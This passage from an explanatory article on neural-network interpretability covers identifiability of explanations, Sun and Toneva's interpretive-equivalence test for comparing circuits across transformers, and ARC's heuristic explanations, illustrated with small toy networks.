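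Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, what researchers can learn about a network depends on how they can interact with it.

The same reasoning applies to circuits. If ablating a circuit makes a model stop refusing harmful requests on the tested prompts, that does not establish that the circuit is the only mechanism for refusal, or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt. In the XOR network, for example, a circuit with perfect accuracy had a backup.

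Joshi and colleagues want researchers to use methods with a proof of what they can recover and under which assumptions. One such method, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in a few respects. If the texts vary enough, it recovers the concepts that changed, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it cannot separate them, just as the puzzle's tests could not separate x₁ from x₂. Researchers therefore still have to check whether their data meet the method's assumptions.

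### Comparing networks without explaining them

Even if we cannot tell which explanation of a network is correct, we may be able to tell whether two networks share an explanation. Sun and Toneva call this interpretive equivalence. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their test first makes variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation the same. It then compares the networks' internal values, using a distance that is small when a linear transformation turns one network's values into the other's and back. If two networks share an explanation, a network should be no closer to its own variant than to the other network. Each round makes two comparisons and counts how often the network's own variant is at least as close. After n rounds with a total count of s, the score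 is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

With 10 rounds, there are 20 comparisons. The score is 1 if the network's own variant is closer in 10 of them, as we would expect by chance, and 0.1 if it is closer in 19.

The two OR networks from earlier show why internal values can reveal a difference that isn't visible in the outputs. On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the only ReLU in the first network has the values 1, 0, 0 and 0. In the second network, the first ReLU has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the second has 0, 0, 0 and 1. We can calculate the first network's value from the second's by subtracting the first ReLU from 1 and adding the second. But we can't calculate the second network's values from the first's, because the first network's ReLU is 0 whether one input is active or both are.

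Sun and Toneva checked the test using known mechanisms for the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and turned each into 100 transformers. Networks with the same mechanism scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the scores also reflected how similar the mechanisms were.

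Sun and Toneva then applied it to the IOI task, where earlier work had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The score averaged 0.13 for models from different families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 for models within the same family. If this holds up, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one many times its size. However, two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

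The test only partly guards against wrong explanations. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva changed components that earlier studies had left out of the circuit, so any mistakes in those studies carry over to the test. A high score also doesn't show what the shared mechanism is. For example, two copies of the network with equal inputs would get a high score, and someone who believed that x₂ was the cause in one copy would then believe the same about the other.

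### Accounting for a behaviour across a distribution

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has proposed a different standard called heuristic explanation. The goal is to find facts that account for how often a behaviour occurs over a distribution of inputs, rather than to test whether an algorithm matches the network under interventions. The explanation is somewhat like a proof, because each fact must follow from the network's weights or from the distribution. Unlike in a proof, quantities are assumed to be independent until someone points out a connection, so the result is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

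In the network with two equal inputs, we might want to explain why the output x₅ always equals x₂. Suppose 0 and 1 are equally likely.

| Facts included | Estimated share of inputs on which x₅ = x₂ |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The network copies x₁ to x₅ | 50% |
| The network copies x₁ to x₅, and x₁ always equals x₂ | 100% |

The mechanism alone leaves the estimate at 50%, so a complete explanation must also include the fact about the inputs. The false claim that x₂ feeds into x₃ would also give 100%, but the weights rule it out because they contain no such connection.

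Such an explanation is easy to write for five variables but much harder for a trained network, where many quantities depend on each other and researchers have to decide which connections to include. When it can be written, it separates facts about the network from facts about its inputs. On the input (1, 0), for example, x₁ no longer equals x₂, but the network still copies x₁ to x₅, so the explanation correctly predicts an output of 1.
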